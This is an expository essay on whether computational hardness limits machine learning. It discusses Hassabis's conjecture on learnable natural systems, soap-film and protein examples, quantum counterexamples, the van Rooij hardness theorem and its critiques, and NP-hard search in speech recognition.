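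The critique also goes too far in treating failure outside the evolved set as guaranteed. The best objection, which milanrosko quotes, is that one can enlarge the evolved set in many ways without any theorem making prediction intractable. milanrosko replied that the argument never rested on NP-hardness, and that as the domain widens, the learned parameters "no longer encode the necessary constraints". That is a good reason to distrust a fixed model on unfamiliar proteins, but it gives no reason to expect a model retrained on a wider range of proteins to fail.

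Hassabis can accept most of this. His conjecture covers only what nature produces, so it doesn't depend on whether arbitrary sequences are intractable. "Survival of the stablest" also predicts a small, regular set of survivors.

Defended this way, the conjecture doesn't cover design. Someone who wants a protein to do a new job has to search among sequences that evolution never filtered. Predicting what a given protein does may be easy even when finding one that does a particular job is very hard. P versus NP is about this gap between checking a solution and finding one. In his lecture, Hassabis presents the search for "the best molecule in chemical space" as another use of his two-stage method. The method may work well there, but the conjecture gives no reason to expect it to.

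### Soap films, rocks and prions

A more literal version of the idea that nature already solves hard problems is that physical systems solve them. Aaronson (2019), who had already tested a famous example of such a system at home, reports in the blog post *NP-complete Problems and Physics* that he has met people who find it obvious that P = NP "in real life", partly because physical systems relax so easily to their ground states, the states of lowest energy.

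The example is the Steiner tree problem, which is to connect a set of points on a flat surface with line segments of the smallest total length, adding extra junctions where they help. The problem is NP-hard. According to computer science folklore, if you dip two glass plates with pegs between them in soapy water, the soap film quickly forms the shortest network. Bringsjord and Taylor argued from this that P = NP, because soap solves the problem in polynomial time, soap obeys classical physics, and a computer can simulate classical physics with only a polynomial slowdown.

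The mistake is in the claim about soap, as a rectangle shows. If pegs stand at the corners of a rectangle 4 inches wide and 3 inches high, the shortest network connecting them has two junctions joined by a horizontal segment, and its length is $4 + 3\sqrt{3} \approx 9.20$ inches. A similar network with a vertical middle segment has length $3 + 4\sqrt{3} \approx 9.93$ inches. The films meet at 120 degrees at both of its junctions, so their pulls balance and no small shift shortens the network, which makes it a local minimum. Soap that settles into this arrangement stays there, although the network is 8% longer than the shortest one.

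Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) describes his attempt to find Steiner trees with soap film, using glass plates, copper rods and suction cups, on standard test instances with three to seven pegs. The film usually formed the shortest tree with three or four pegs, but did worse with more. Dipping the same pegs twice could give two entirely different trees. Some films enclosed triangular bubbles, which no Steiner tree can contain, and some failed to connect all the pegs. Even with four or five pegs, a film could take about ten seconds to relax from a poor arrangement to a better one. Instances this small can't establish how the time grows with the number of pegs, but the results refute the claim that soap film always finds the shortest tree.

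Aaronson compares the film to a rock in a mountain crevice, which could reach lower ground by first rolling up and over the edge but never does. He expects the same problem in any method that relies on a system settling to its lowest energy, including protein folding. He suggests that natural proteins mostly avoid it because they evolved not to have local minima where they could get stuck, since an organism whose proteins folded unpredictably would be at a disadvantage. Proteins still get stuck sometimes, as with prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. Aaronson sees no reason why a protein engineered to represent a hard 3-SAT instance should fold as quickly or reliably as natural ones.

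Hassabis says both that physics solves the folding problem and that survival leaves behind learnable structure, but he does not distinguish these two reasons. The engineered protein obeys the same physics as natural proteins and differs only in its history of selection, so if Aaronson is right, selection explains why natural proteins fold reliably. In that case, the fact that nature solves a problem is weak evidence that a computer can do so where selection has not acted.

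A reader of the 2019 post asked whether some natural principle might make practical problems easy. Aaronson joked that all easy problems are easy, and said the challenge is to figure out which ones they are. The same challenge applies to Hassabis's conjecture. If "natural" came to mean "regular enough to learn", the conjecture would be true by definition, so it needs testing on natural systems that nobody picked for their regularity.

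### Chaos and glass

Hassabis himself said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that chaotic systems "could be difficult to model". In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, extending a forecast by 20 days with the same accuracy requires starting measurements about a thousand times more precise, and extending it by 40 days requires measurements about a million times more precise.

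Yet a million times more precision adds only about 20 binary digits to each measured quantity. A computer can easily handle the extra digits, but no instrument can measure that precisely. Whether chaos refutes the conjecture therefore depends on what counts as the pattern. No learner can predict the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead from coarse measurements, but a learner may still be able to predict the near future or the long-run averages.

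Colbrook and colleagues at the University of Cambridge constructed "adversaries", systems designed to show where learning from data must fail. They found two main causes of failure. An algorithm may be unable to determine when it has enough data for a reliable answer, or the patterns may be hidden or hard to tell apart. Colbrook says the common assumption that more data will eventually make learning work is "often wrong". These systems show that not every system is learnable, but because they were constructed, they don't settle whether natural systems are.

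Weather is the strongest case for Hassabis, because machine learning predicts it well even though it is chaotic. Conventional forecasts solve the equations of fluid motion, which takes a lot of computation. His lecture lists weather forecasting among the areas where learned systems have reached the state of the art. They do this for forecasts days ahead, while the starting measurements are still accurate enough. But his own explanation doesn't fit this success well, because storms don't last and nothing selects them for stability. A better explanation is that the same physical laws operate every day, so decades of records contain many examples of how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

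He also points to Veo, Google's video generator, which learned from videos to show liquids flowing and squeezing through presses. This is evidence that Veo learned some regularities in how liquids move, but weaker evidence than a forecast, because a generated splash only has to look plausible, while a forecast has to predict what a particular storm will do.

In a spin glass, a magnetic material, the forces between atoms conflict, so no arrangement satisfies all of them and there are very many local energy minima. Finding the lowest-energy state can be extremely hard. But a real spin glass gets stuck long before it reaches that state, in an arrangement that depends on how the material cooled. Nature generates this stuck arrangement rather than the lowest-energy one, so failing to find the lowest-energy one would not count against Hassabis's conjecture. A learner could plausibly predict the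 stuck arrangement's average properties but not the direction of each atom's magnetism. Glass can also last for ages because it is stuck, so survival alone doesn't guarantee that something follows a simple rule.

### Quantum systems

Quantum systems are the most serious threat to the conjecture. Describing $n$ quantum bits can take $2^n$ numbers, and Shor's algorithm lets a quantum computer factor large numbers in polynomial time, which no known classical method can do. If a quantum computer counts as part of nature, the conjecture seems to imply that an ordinary computer could also learn to factor large numbers efficiently. Hassabis himself gives factoring as an example of something an ordinary computer may be unable to do this way. He could reply that a quantum computer is man-made, so the conjecture doesn't cover it.

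He suggested in his lecture that classical models of some quantum systems might have implications for P = NP. The connection is loose, because even if ordinary computers could imitate every quantum computer, this would not give us a known fast method for NP-complete problems, since none is known for quantum computers either. Aaronson cites a proof that a quantum search ignoring the structure of a formula needs about $2^{n/2}$ steps to find a satisfying assignment for $n$ variables.

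Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) discusses the conjecture in almost its original words, and first explains why an apparent counterexample doesn't count against it. In 2024 a Google quantum chip took minutes to draw random samples from a complicated quantum state, a task that would take the best classical computers $10^{25}$ years. A second run gives a list of results that looks unrelated to the first, so no experiment can confirm or refute a prediction about the list, and there is no pattern for a model to learn.

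Unsolved problems in chemistry don't refute the conjecture either. Nobody understands the electronic structure of FeMoco, the molecule at the center of the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into a form living things can use. But FeMoco is one molecule, and a single instance can't be hard in the sense of complexity theory. The essay suggests that the main obstacle for AI here may be a lack of training data, and that a quantum computer could supply it. An ordinary network could then make the predictions. It is unclear whether that would count as a success under the conjecture, since the network would run on a classical machine but the discovery would have needed a quantum one.

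For a real counterexample, the essay imagines a family of quantum systems of growing size $N$, with some measurable feature that depends on adjustable parameters. The feature must meet three conditions:

- A quantum computer can calculate it efficiently, so the signal can't be exponentially faint.
- An ideal quantum computer could verify it, so there is a fact to be right or wrong about.
- It is hard for classical computers to calculate on average, when the parameters are random.

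The last condition requires more than worst-case hardness, because nature might never produce the hard cases. If all three conditions hold, there may be no classical model of polynomial size that can make the predictions, even with training data. In random quantum circuits, Google has demonstrated one candidate signal, a quantity related to how a disturbance in one part of a system spreads to the rest. But people designed those circuits, and Quantum Frontiers leaves open how common such signals are in nature.

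Hassabis knows about the objection. Walczak, in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, quotes him as saying on a DeepMind podcast that his quantum computing friends "would say there are limits". In *Daedalus* he answered that current quantum theory may be incomplete, and that there may be a simpler underlying description that is easier for classical machines. Without such a discovery, the unrestricted conjecture conflicts with what most physicists and cryptographers believe.

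### What "efficiently" would have to mean

Nobody can test the conjecture until someone defines "efficiently". When Lex Fridman suggested a complexity class of "learnable natural systems", Hassabis replied that he and a few colleagues were working on whether there should be such a new class. The *Daedalus* interview still states the idea informally.

One could start from a family of natural systems of size $N$, a distribution $D_N$ over the instances that nature produces, and a measurable quantity $f_N(x)$ for each instance $x$. A learner sees some observations and outputs a model $h$. With high probability over those observations, the model should satisfy

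$$\Pr_{x \sim D_N}\big[\,|h(x) - f_N(x)| > \tau\,\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest error that counts as correct and $\varepsilon$ is the accepted failure rate. "Efficiently" would then mean that the number of observations, their precision, the training time and the running time of $h$ all grow at most polynomially in $N$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

Counting the training time matters because a table of answers would pass the test at any fixed problem size if computing done in advance were ignored. Hassabis is right that discussions of P versus NP usually leave such computing out, but the word "discovered" in his conjecture suggests that it should be counted, along with the decades of laboratory work behind AlphaFold's training data.

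Theorists have already defined something close to the class Hassabis wants. *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners* (2023) introduces a class, HeurBPP/samp, meant to capture everything that classical machines can learn. Roughly, it contains the problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve on most inputs when it also receives labelled samples. The paper also distinguishes identifying the rule behind some data from evaluating it on new inputs. Hassabis's "discovered and modelled" seems to require both. *Quantum machine learning advantages beyond hardness of evaluation* (2025) proves, under assumptions from complexity theory, that for some quantum functions even identifying the rule is hard for a classical learner but feasible for a quantum one.

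Someone has to fix the distribution $D_N$ before the test, as with Fortnow's practical instances. It is also unclear whether a learner should face only new cases of a familiar kind. The standard theory of learning assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, which Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), considers its most serious drawback. He writes that this assumption fits a student preparing for an exam with last year's questions, but not an Einstein predicting phenomena unlike any yet observed. If "discovered" includes that kind of science, the condition above is too weak.

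Proteins are a poor test of how the computation needed for learning grows with $N$. Large proteins mostly consist of sections that fold more or less independently, so predicting the structure of one ten times as long may involve little more than solving ten familiar problems. Magnets and the lattice models of quantum physics are better tests because researchers can enlarge them without dividing them into separate parts. Researchers could hold the accuracy fixed and measure the total computation needed for learning as the system grows. Going from 50 particles to 100 multiplies that computation by eight if it grows as $N^3$, and by about $10^{15}$ if it grows as $2^N$.

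## The view that hardness results limit what learning can do

A trained network is an algorithm, so if a task is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no network can solve every instance both correctly and quickly. Some people conclude that complexity theory limits what AI can do, regardless of any regularities in nature. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, the investment firm Pebblebed calls computational hardness "a sturdier foundation" than intuitions about intelligence for thinking about AI's capabilities. The argument is usually informal, but one group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists has turned it into a theorem.

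### Learning human behaviour as a formal problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. The data contain no errors and come from the true distribution of human behaviour. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, which guarantees that a good enough program exists.

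Their formal problem, AI-by-Learning, encodes each situation $s$ as a string of $n$ bits. For each situation, some set $B_s$ of the possible behaviours $B$ counts as human-like. Ingenia receives samples from a distribution $D$ of situations paired with behaviours, and a limit $K$ on the length of the program. With probability at least $\delta(n)$, Ingenia must find a program $A$ within that limit such that

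$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. Both $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Suppose each situation has two possible behaviours, only one of them human-like, and that $n = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1/n$. A program then passes if it is right 50.01% of the time.

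The proof uses an intermediate problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues admit is somewhat unnatural. The input is a way to sample pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ has $n$ bits and $y$ has one, and a size limit $k$, with a promise that one of two cases holds. Either some efficient program of size at most $k$ always predicts $y$ from $x$, or no program of that size is right with probability above $1/2 + 1/2^{n^{1-c}}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The task is to decide which case holds. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 1/2$, the margin over a coin toss in the second case is at most $2^{-100}$.

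Distinguishing the two cases is intractable, even though they are almost as different as they could be. This follows from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which answered a question theorists had been asking since about 1990. Because his reductions use randomness, the precise conclusion is that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the cases unless such algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

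Now suppose someone had a fast learner for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to settle Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the learner pairs $(x, y)$ as if $x$ were a situation and $y$ a person's response, with $K = k$.
2. Test the program it returns on fresh pairs.
3. Repeat many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" otherwise.

If a perfect program exists, the learner has to succeed in a non-negligible share of runs. Even if it succeeds in only one run out of a hundred, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. If no program of size $k$ beats chance, any program the learner returns can pass the test only by luck. In the 50.01% example, a few billion test pairs per run make this very unlikely, and the number of pairs needed grows only polynomially with $n$. A fast learner would therefore solve an intractable problem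 quickly, so no such learner exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that scaling up to situations of real-world complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data, so human-level AI is not inevitable. They say any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They apply the same argument to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because a quick way to assemble the pieces would be a quick way to solve the whole problem. They allow that everything people do with their minds might be computable in polynomial time, but they argue that finding the program is the hard part.

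### One letter for two distributions

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues use $D$ for two different things. They introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets it be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. In step 1 above, a learner that is supposed to work on human behaviour therefore receives data that may have nothing to do with people, and nothing guarantees that it will still work.

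The paper's appendix requires a learner that succeeds "regardless of the distribution", and the proof can work under that definition. But the problem is then to learn an arbitrary efficiently computable function from examples, and theorists have known since the 1980s that some such functions are infeasible to learn.

Guerzhoy illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the right label for an ImageNet photograph" doesn't change the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, although neural networks had learned to do it well by 2012. It would also show that no learner can distinguish images with an average brightness above 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from darker ones.

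The objection also undercuts the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty because Ingenia's conditions are ideal. Clean data and a low pass mark make the task easier than the real one, but having to succeed on every distribution may make it much harder. A system that is wrong in exponentially many situations can still be wrong in only a vanishing share of the $2^n$ possible ones, as in the padded problem of Hemaspaandra and Williams.

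One way to try to repair the proof is to argue that human behaviour is so varied that its distribution is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy replies that nobody has shown this and that it looks false, since people's chess moves, for example, mostly obey the rules of chess. A better argument is that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including some whose results look random, such as cryptographic hash functions. That part of human behaviour might be infeasible to learn.

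Guerzhoy answers that much depends on what the data include. If they include the intermediate steps, learning may become easy. If they omit the secret pad that someone used to encrypt a message, predicting the message is impossible but also uninteresting, because another person without the pad couldn't predict it either, so a machine that fails is no less human-like. People may also run only algorithms close to known ones, whose code could be in the training data. Finally, every learning method is biased towards some patterns, and a hardness proof would have to show that no method's biases happen to suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

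The theorem's own assumptions create a further obstacle. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a short enough human-like program exists and allow that it runs fast. If $D$ is fixed as the actual distribution of human behaviour, then some learning procedure ignores its data and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write this procedure, but it exists and is fast, so the restricted problem can't be intractable in the formal sense. A hardness theorem needs a whole class of distributions, for the same reason that a single formula can't be NP-hard. A repaired version would have to describe the class of possible human behaviours that an engineer couldn't rule out in advance, and prove that this class contains hard cases.

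Guerzhoy's critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. A follow-up, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), questions whether sceptics who think the mind is physical can take P ≠ NP for granted. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept such an unlikely event.

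That inference seems hasty, because evolution had to produce language users only once, at one level of complexity, which doesn't show how the difficulty grows. As with proteins, evolution's success also doesn't show that its search was fast. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* argues more simply that if complexity forbade general intelligence, people wouldn't have it. This rules out an absolute bar, but van Rooij and colleagues claim only that nobody can find the program in a realistic time.

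### Ways round the worst case

Most people who cite complexity as a limit on AI don't have a theorem about learning in mind. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who can make progress on them need not fear, at least for now, for lack of work. The writer Ramez Naam applied the idea to AI systems that design their successors. If designing intelligence is a problem of difficulty $N^2$, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself. (The figure presumably comes from $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which is about 70% of 2.)

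Gwern Branwen quotes both of them in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, and replies to Naam that the AI could copy itself to produce a successor 100% as intelligent. Branwen then reconstructs the general argument, which holds that most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or worse, and that no agent can solve such tasks except at small sizes. The best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger instances than its rivals, so it gains only slightly more and has little effect in the long run. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises but considers every one of them questionable or false.

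The premise about NP-hard tasks does not distinguish between worst cases and typical ones. Solvers have found exact shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities. A planning program cited in the essay solved a satisfiability instance with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. When finding an exact answer takes too much computation, an approximation may be enough. By 2007, researchers knew that a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

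People can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its location. Of the approaches in the essay, this one is the furthest from what a hardness theorem covers, because the robot no longer has to solve the hard problem.

Branwen's argument about constant factors is weaker, because they help least on the problems that make hardness look like a barrier. Complexity classes ignore constant factors by design, so two agents can face the same growth rate while one is thousands of times faster, thanks to better code and chips. Branwen suggests this could double the size of the problems an agent can handle, or multiply it by ten or more. That is right when running time grows as $n^2$, since a thousandfold speed-up then multiplies the feasible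 size by about 32. If running time grows as $2^n$, the same speed-up adds only ten variables.

But a small advantage can be enough to win. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. Under the rating formula, the program would score about 94% of the points in single games against him, and Branwen calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Branwen also quotes Aaronson's observation that P ≠ NP would limit brains as much as computers, and that robots would only need imperfect heuristics better than ours. These points apply to competition and don't help someone who needs a correct answer to one large instance.

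Mark Nelson, in *NP-hard problems aren't always hard*, also stresses that the worst cases may be rare, which makes NP-hardness too weak a basis for cryptography and not necessarily an obstacle for AI. He adds that computers failed to compose great symphonies because nobody knew what the algorithm should be, not because a known algorithm took exponential time. The task also had no formal statement that a hardness theorem could apply to. The term "human-like" in the Ingenia theorem has the same problem.

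People don't solve NP-hard problems exactly either. Šekrst (2020), in *AI-Completeness*, reports experiments in which people's travelling-salesman tours were close to the best known or far better than those of familiar heuristics. In another experiment, combining a group's tours produced a better tour than most members had found. She concludes that human-level AI doesn't require exact solutions to hard problems. This is a good answer to the view that intelligence consists in solving NP-hard problems, although the experiments don't show how well people would do as the number of cities grows. It doesn't answer van Rooij and colleagues, whose hardness result concerns building a mind rather than what the mind does once built.

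Most of the essay's arguments also don't apply to the theorem, which already covers randomised learners and approximations barely better than guessing. The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* describes complexity results as mainly about "deterministic, fully general solutions". Only "fully general" fits this theorem, and Guerzhoy's objection applies to that generality.

Branwen goes too far when he concludes that complexity classes offer little guidance about what AI can do. The LessWrong commenter replies that complexity is "a decent heuristic", especially the average-case complexity of an approximation. Sorting takes about $n \log n$ steps, which is good evidence that sorting is easy, and the lack of any known polynomial-time method for simulating quantum mechanics is good evidence that the simulation is hard. Average-case complexity is more useful than worst-case complexity because it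 is closer to what an application needs, but someone has to describe the application's instances in order to use it.

### The premise that a limit needs

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out a fast, exact method for all instances. To get from there to a limit on a particular application, someone has to add a premise about that application's instances. Take the size $n$ and the distribution $D_n$ of instances that it produces, and decide what counts as an acceptable answer and what failure rate $\varepsilon$ is tolerable. The premise is that every program $A$ that fits in the available memory and stops within the available time satisfies

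$$\Pr_{x \sim D_n}\big[A(x)\ \text{is acceptable}\big] < 1 - \varepsilon.$$

A network with its weights is such a program, so if the premise holds, no amount of training can help. Without the memory limit, the premise would be false, because a program could store a table of all the answers.

A firm might plan routes with 200 stops, accept any tour within 2% of the shortest, and tolerate one failure in a hundred. Suppose it has a gigabyte for the program and a minute for each route. To show that no program can meet these requirements, a critic would have to show that every program that fits in a gigabyte fails to find such a tour within a minute on more than 1% of the firm's routes. The NP-hardness of the travelling salesman problem doesn't imply this, and the record tours make it very implausible.

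NP-hardness also doesn't determine the input size at which a problem becomes impractical to solve. Van Rooij and colleagues expect astronomical costs at "medium to large" $n$, but supporting that claim requires a growth rate and a starting point as well as a hardness proof. Theorists often derive exponential growth rates for NP-hard problems by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is unproven.

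A critic needs a different premise when a good program exists but training might not find it. This is the case for a cipher with a secret 128-bit key, and for human behaviour if van Rooij and colleagues are right that a human-like program exists. The critic then has to specify which distributions are possible given everything the developers know before they see the data, and how likely each one is. The premise is that any training procedure the developers could write and have the resources to run would probably fail on a distribution drawn from that collection. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe this for ciphers with randomly chosen keys. For human behaviour, the theorem shows only that each fast learner fails on some distribution that a fast program can sample, and that distribution may have nothing to do with people.

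Claims of success also need a stated distribution. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves this for an agent with a fixed score on each of a finite list of tasks. The agent's average score depends on how much weight each task gets, and the lowest average any weighting can give is its score on its worst task. An agent that scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 on three tasks averages 0.65 if they count equally and 0.10 if only the last one counts.

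## Speech recognition: was the hard part a search problem?

Fortnow lists voice recognition among the problems once thought impossible, and a theorem seems to support him. For decades, engineers described recognition as a search for the most likely string of words, and that search is NP-hard for general models. If learning had overcome that difficulty, speech would be good evidence that training can stand in for a fast algorithm for NP. We can check whether it did from published experiments, which separate errors made by the search from errors in the model it used.

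### Choosing the likeliest words

A recogniser starts with a sound $X$, cut into short slices $x_1, \dots, x_T$, often a hundred per second. The older approach looks for the word string $W$ that is most probable given the sound. By Bayes' rule, this is the string that maximises $P(X \mid W)\,P(W)$. A language model, estimated from text, gives $P(W)$, the probability that someone would say those words. An acoustic model gives $P(X \mid W)$, the probability that those words would produce the sound $X$.

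The standard acoustic model was a hidden Markov model. It treats speech as a walk through hidden states, each standing for a piece of a speech sound. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state produces slices of sound with its own probabilities. People stretch and shorten sounds, so many state sequences fit the same words, and the probability of the sound is a sum over all the sequences that fit $W$:

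$$P(X \mid W) = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_T} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\,P(x_t \mid s_t).$$

Take a toy model with two states, S for the consonant in "see" and V for its vowel. A walk starts in either with probability 0.5. From S it stays in S with probability 0.6 and moves to V with probability 0.4. From V it stays with probability 0.7 and moves to S with probability 0.3. S produces a hiss 80% of the time and a tone 20%, while V produces a hiss 10% of the time and a tone 90%. The recording is hiss, hiss, tone. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable state sequence by filling in a table from left to right in time:

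| Step | Sound | Best path ending in S | Best path ending in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hiss | S: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | V: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 2 | hiss | S–S: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192 | S–V: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016 |
| 3 | tone | S–S–S: 0.192 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.02304 | S–S–V: 0.192 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.06912 |

At step 2 a path can reach S from S (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24) or from V (0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015), and the algorithm keeps only the more probable one. It can safely discard the other because any later steps would multiply both probabilities by the same factors. The most probable path overall is S–S–V. With $N$ states the algorithm compares $N^2$ transitions at each step, or about $T \cdot N^2$ over $T$ steps. For ten seconds of sound and a thousand states, that is about a billion comparisons, although there are $10^{3000}$ possible state sequences.

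### Where NP-hardness enters

Viterbi finds the most probable path, but the formula defines the answer as the most probable word string, and the best path can belong to a different string. Suppose one string has a single path with probability 0.04 and another has three paths with probability 0.03 each. The best path belongs to the first string, but the second string is more probable because its paths sum to 0.09.

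Computing the sum for one given string is easy. The program fills in the same table but adds the incoming paths instead of keeping the larger one. In the toy example the total is about 0.111, of which the best path contributes 62%. Finding the string with the largest sum is hard. The program can no longer throw away a weak path, because that path may belong to a string that has the largest sum once its other paths are added. So it has to track every word string separately, and the number of strings grows exponentially with length.

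Joshua Goodman's thesis *Parsing Inside-Out* (1998) proves that this is a real obstacle by turning any 3-SAT formula into a hidden Markov model. For Cook's four-clause formula, which is true when $a$ and $b$ are true and $c$ and $d$ are false, the model first secretly picks one of the clauses at random. It then writes four digits, each 1, 2 or 3, which select one literal from each clause in order. Finally, it writes T or F at random for each variable, except that it must make the selected literal true in the clause it picked.

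Every path through this model has the same probability, $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{81} \times \frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{2592}$, so Viterbi can return any of them, and the result gives no information about the formula. But some strings have more paths than others. The string 1212TTFF selects $a$, $b$, $a$ and $\lnot c$, all of them true, so all four secret choices could have produced it and its probability is $4/2592 = 1/648$. If any selected literal is false, the string has at most three paths. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some string reaches $1/648$, so a fast way to find the most probable string would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

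With a hundred clauses, though, missing one lowers the probability by only 1%, so Goodman's proof does not rule out a fast method for finding a nearly best string. Lyngsø and Pedersen (2001), in *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models*, proved that even approximating the highest probability within any constant factor is NP-hard, so no such method exists unless P = NP. Casacuberta and de la Higuera had shown in 2000 that finding the most probable string is NP-hard for probabilistic automata, close relatives of hidden Markov models, even when the automata contain no loops.

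These proofs build a special model for each formula, and a model trained on speech need not resemble any of them. In *Finding the Most Probable String and the Consensus String*, de la Higuera and Oncina (2011) trace the difficulty to ambiguity, since the Viterbi algorithm solves the problem when each string has only one path. They also give an algorithm for strings of bounded length. Its running time grows with $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the best string. At most $1/p$ beginnings of any given length can have probability $p$ or more, so if the best string has probability 0.1, the algorithm never needs to keep more than ten beginnings of the same length. In Goodman's models, $p$ shrinks exponentially as the formula grows, so the algorithm becomes impractically slow. But when someone speaks clearly, a good recogniser should put much of its probability on one transcript.

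### How recognisers avoided the exact search

Engineers had a practical search method before these results. In the 1970s Bruce Lowerre's Harpy system introduced beam search, which extends a limited number of promising partial transcripts at each step and drops the rest. If a recogniser chooses among 10,000 word pieces and keeps 12 candidates, it scores at most 2.4 million extensions for a 20-piece transcript, whereas there are $10^{80}$ possible strings. Beam search can miss the best string, because it cannot recover a beginning it has dropped.

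In 1990, Douglas Paul of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described an exact tree search that took time exponential in the number of words, and a second version that took linear time but approximated some of the probabilities. In 1992 he extended the method to richer models. It was no longer guaranteed to find the best answer, but he reported that it rarely missed. Woszczyna (1998) presented a recogniser with a vocabulary of up to 65,000 words that worked in real time, 200 times faster than the system it started from.

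Most recognisers also replaced the sum over paths with the single best path, which removes the source of the NP-hardness. Zhou, Schlüter and Ney (2020), in *Full-Sum Decoding for Hybrid HMM based Speech Recognition using LSTM Language Model*, compared the two methods using the same models on telephone conversations and audiobooks, with a beam search in both cases. Summing over paths never lowered the error rate by more than 0.3 percentage points, and in several comparisons it made no difference. They suggest that the sum and the maximum hardly differ when a model is confident about a few paths. The NP-hard version of the problem was therefore barely worth solving, at least on recordings like these.

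### Better models, smaller beams

Neural networks entered speech recognition in two stages. In hybrid systems, a network estimated how well each slice of sound matched each state of a hidden Markov model, and the rest of the model stayed in place. End-to-end networks then replaced the whole system, converting sound directly into word pieces. Many of them base the probability of each piece on the sound and all the pieces before it.

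End-to-end models make the search harder in theory, because the probability of each next token depends on everything written so far. Two different partial transcripts therefore never reach the same state, so the Viterbi algorithm can't discard the less probable one. Yet the beams, the sets of candidate transcripts kept during the search, became much smaller. *Improved training of end-to-end attention models for speech recognition* (Zeyer, Irie and colleagues, 2018) reports that hybrid systems could need thousands of candidates at a time, while end-to-end systems usually needed about ten.

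Zeyer and colleagues also ran the most useful test of whether search was the problem, and wrote that they seemed to have not a search problem "but a model problem". For each recording, they compared the network's score for its own output with its score for the correct transcript. If the correct transcript scored higher, the search had missed it. If the wrong output scored higher, a better search could not have helped. On the harder recordings of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobooks, the search missed a higher-scoring correct transcript in 1.70% of cases with a beam of 4 and in 0.20% with a beam of 32. Widening the beam removed nearly all of these misses but lowered the word error rate only from 15.49% to 15.34%. Adding a language model trained on 800 million words lowered it from 15.39% to 12.76%, a reduction about 17 times as large.

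A more recent experiment found the same imbalance in a much stronger system. Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, trained a network to correct a recogniser's draft transcripts. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next piece, search errors affected 0.88% of the harder test sentences, while the model scored a wrong transcript above the correct one in 39.61%. A beam search that kept 64 candidates cut the search errors to 0.07% but left the model errors at about 40%. The beam often contained a better transcript than the one chosen. Picking the most accurate of the 64 candidates every time would have given a word error rate of 1.95%, compared with 4.46% from picking the highest-scoring one.

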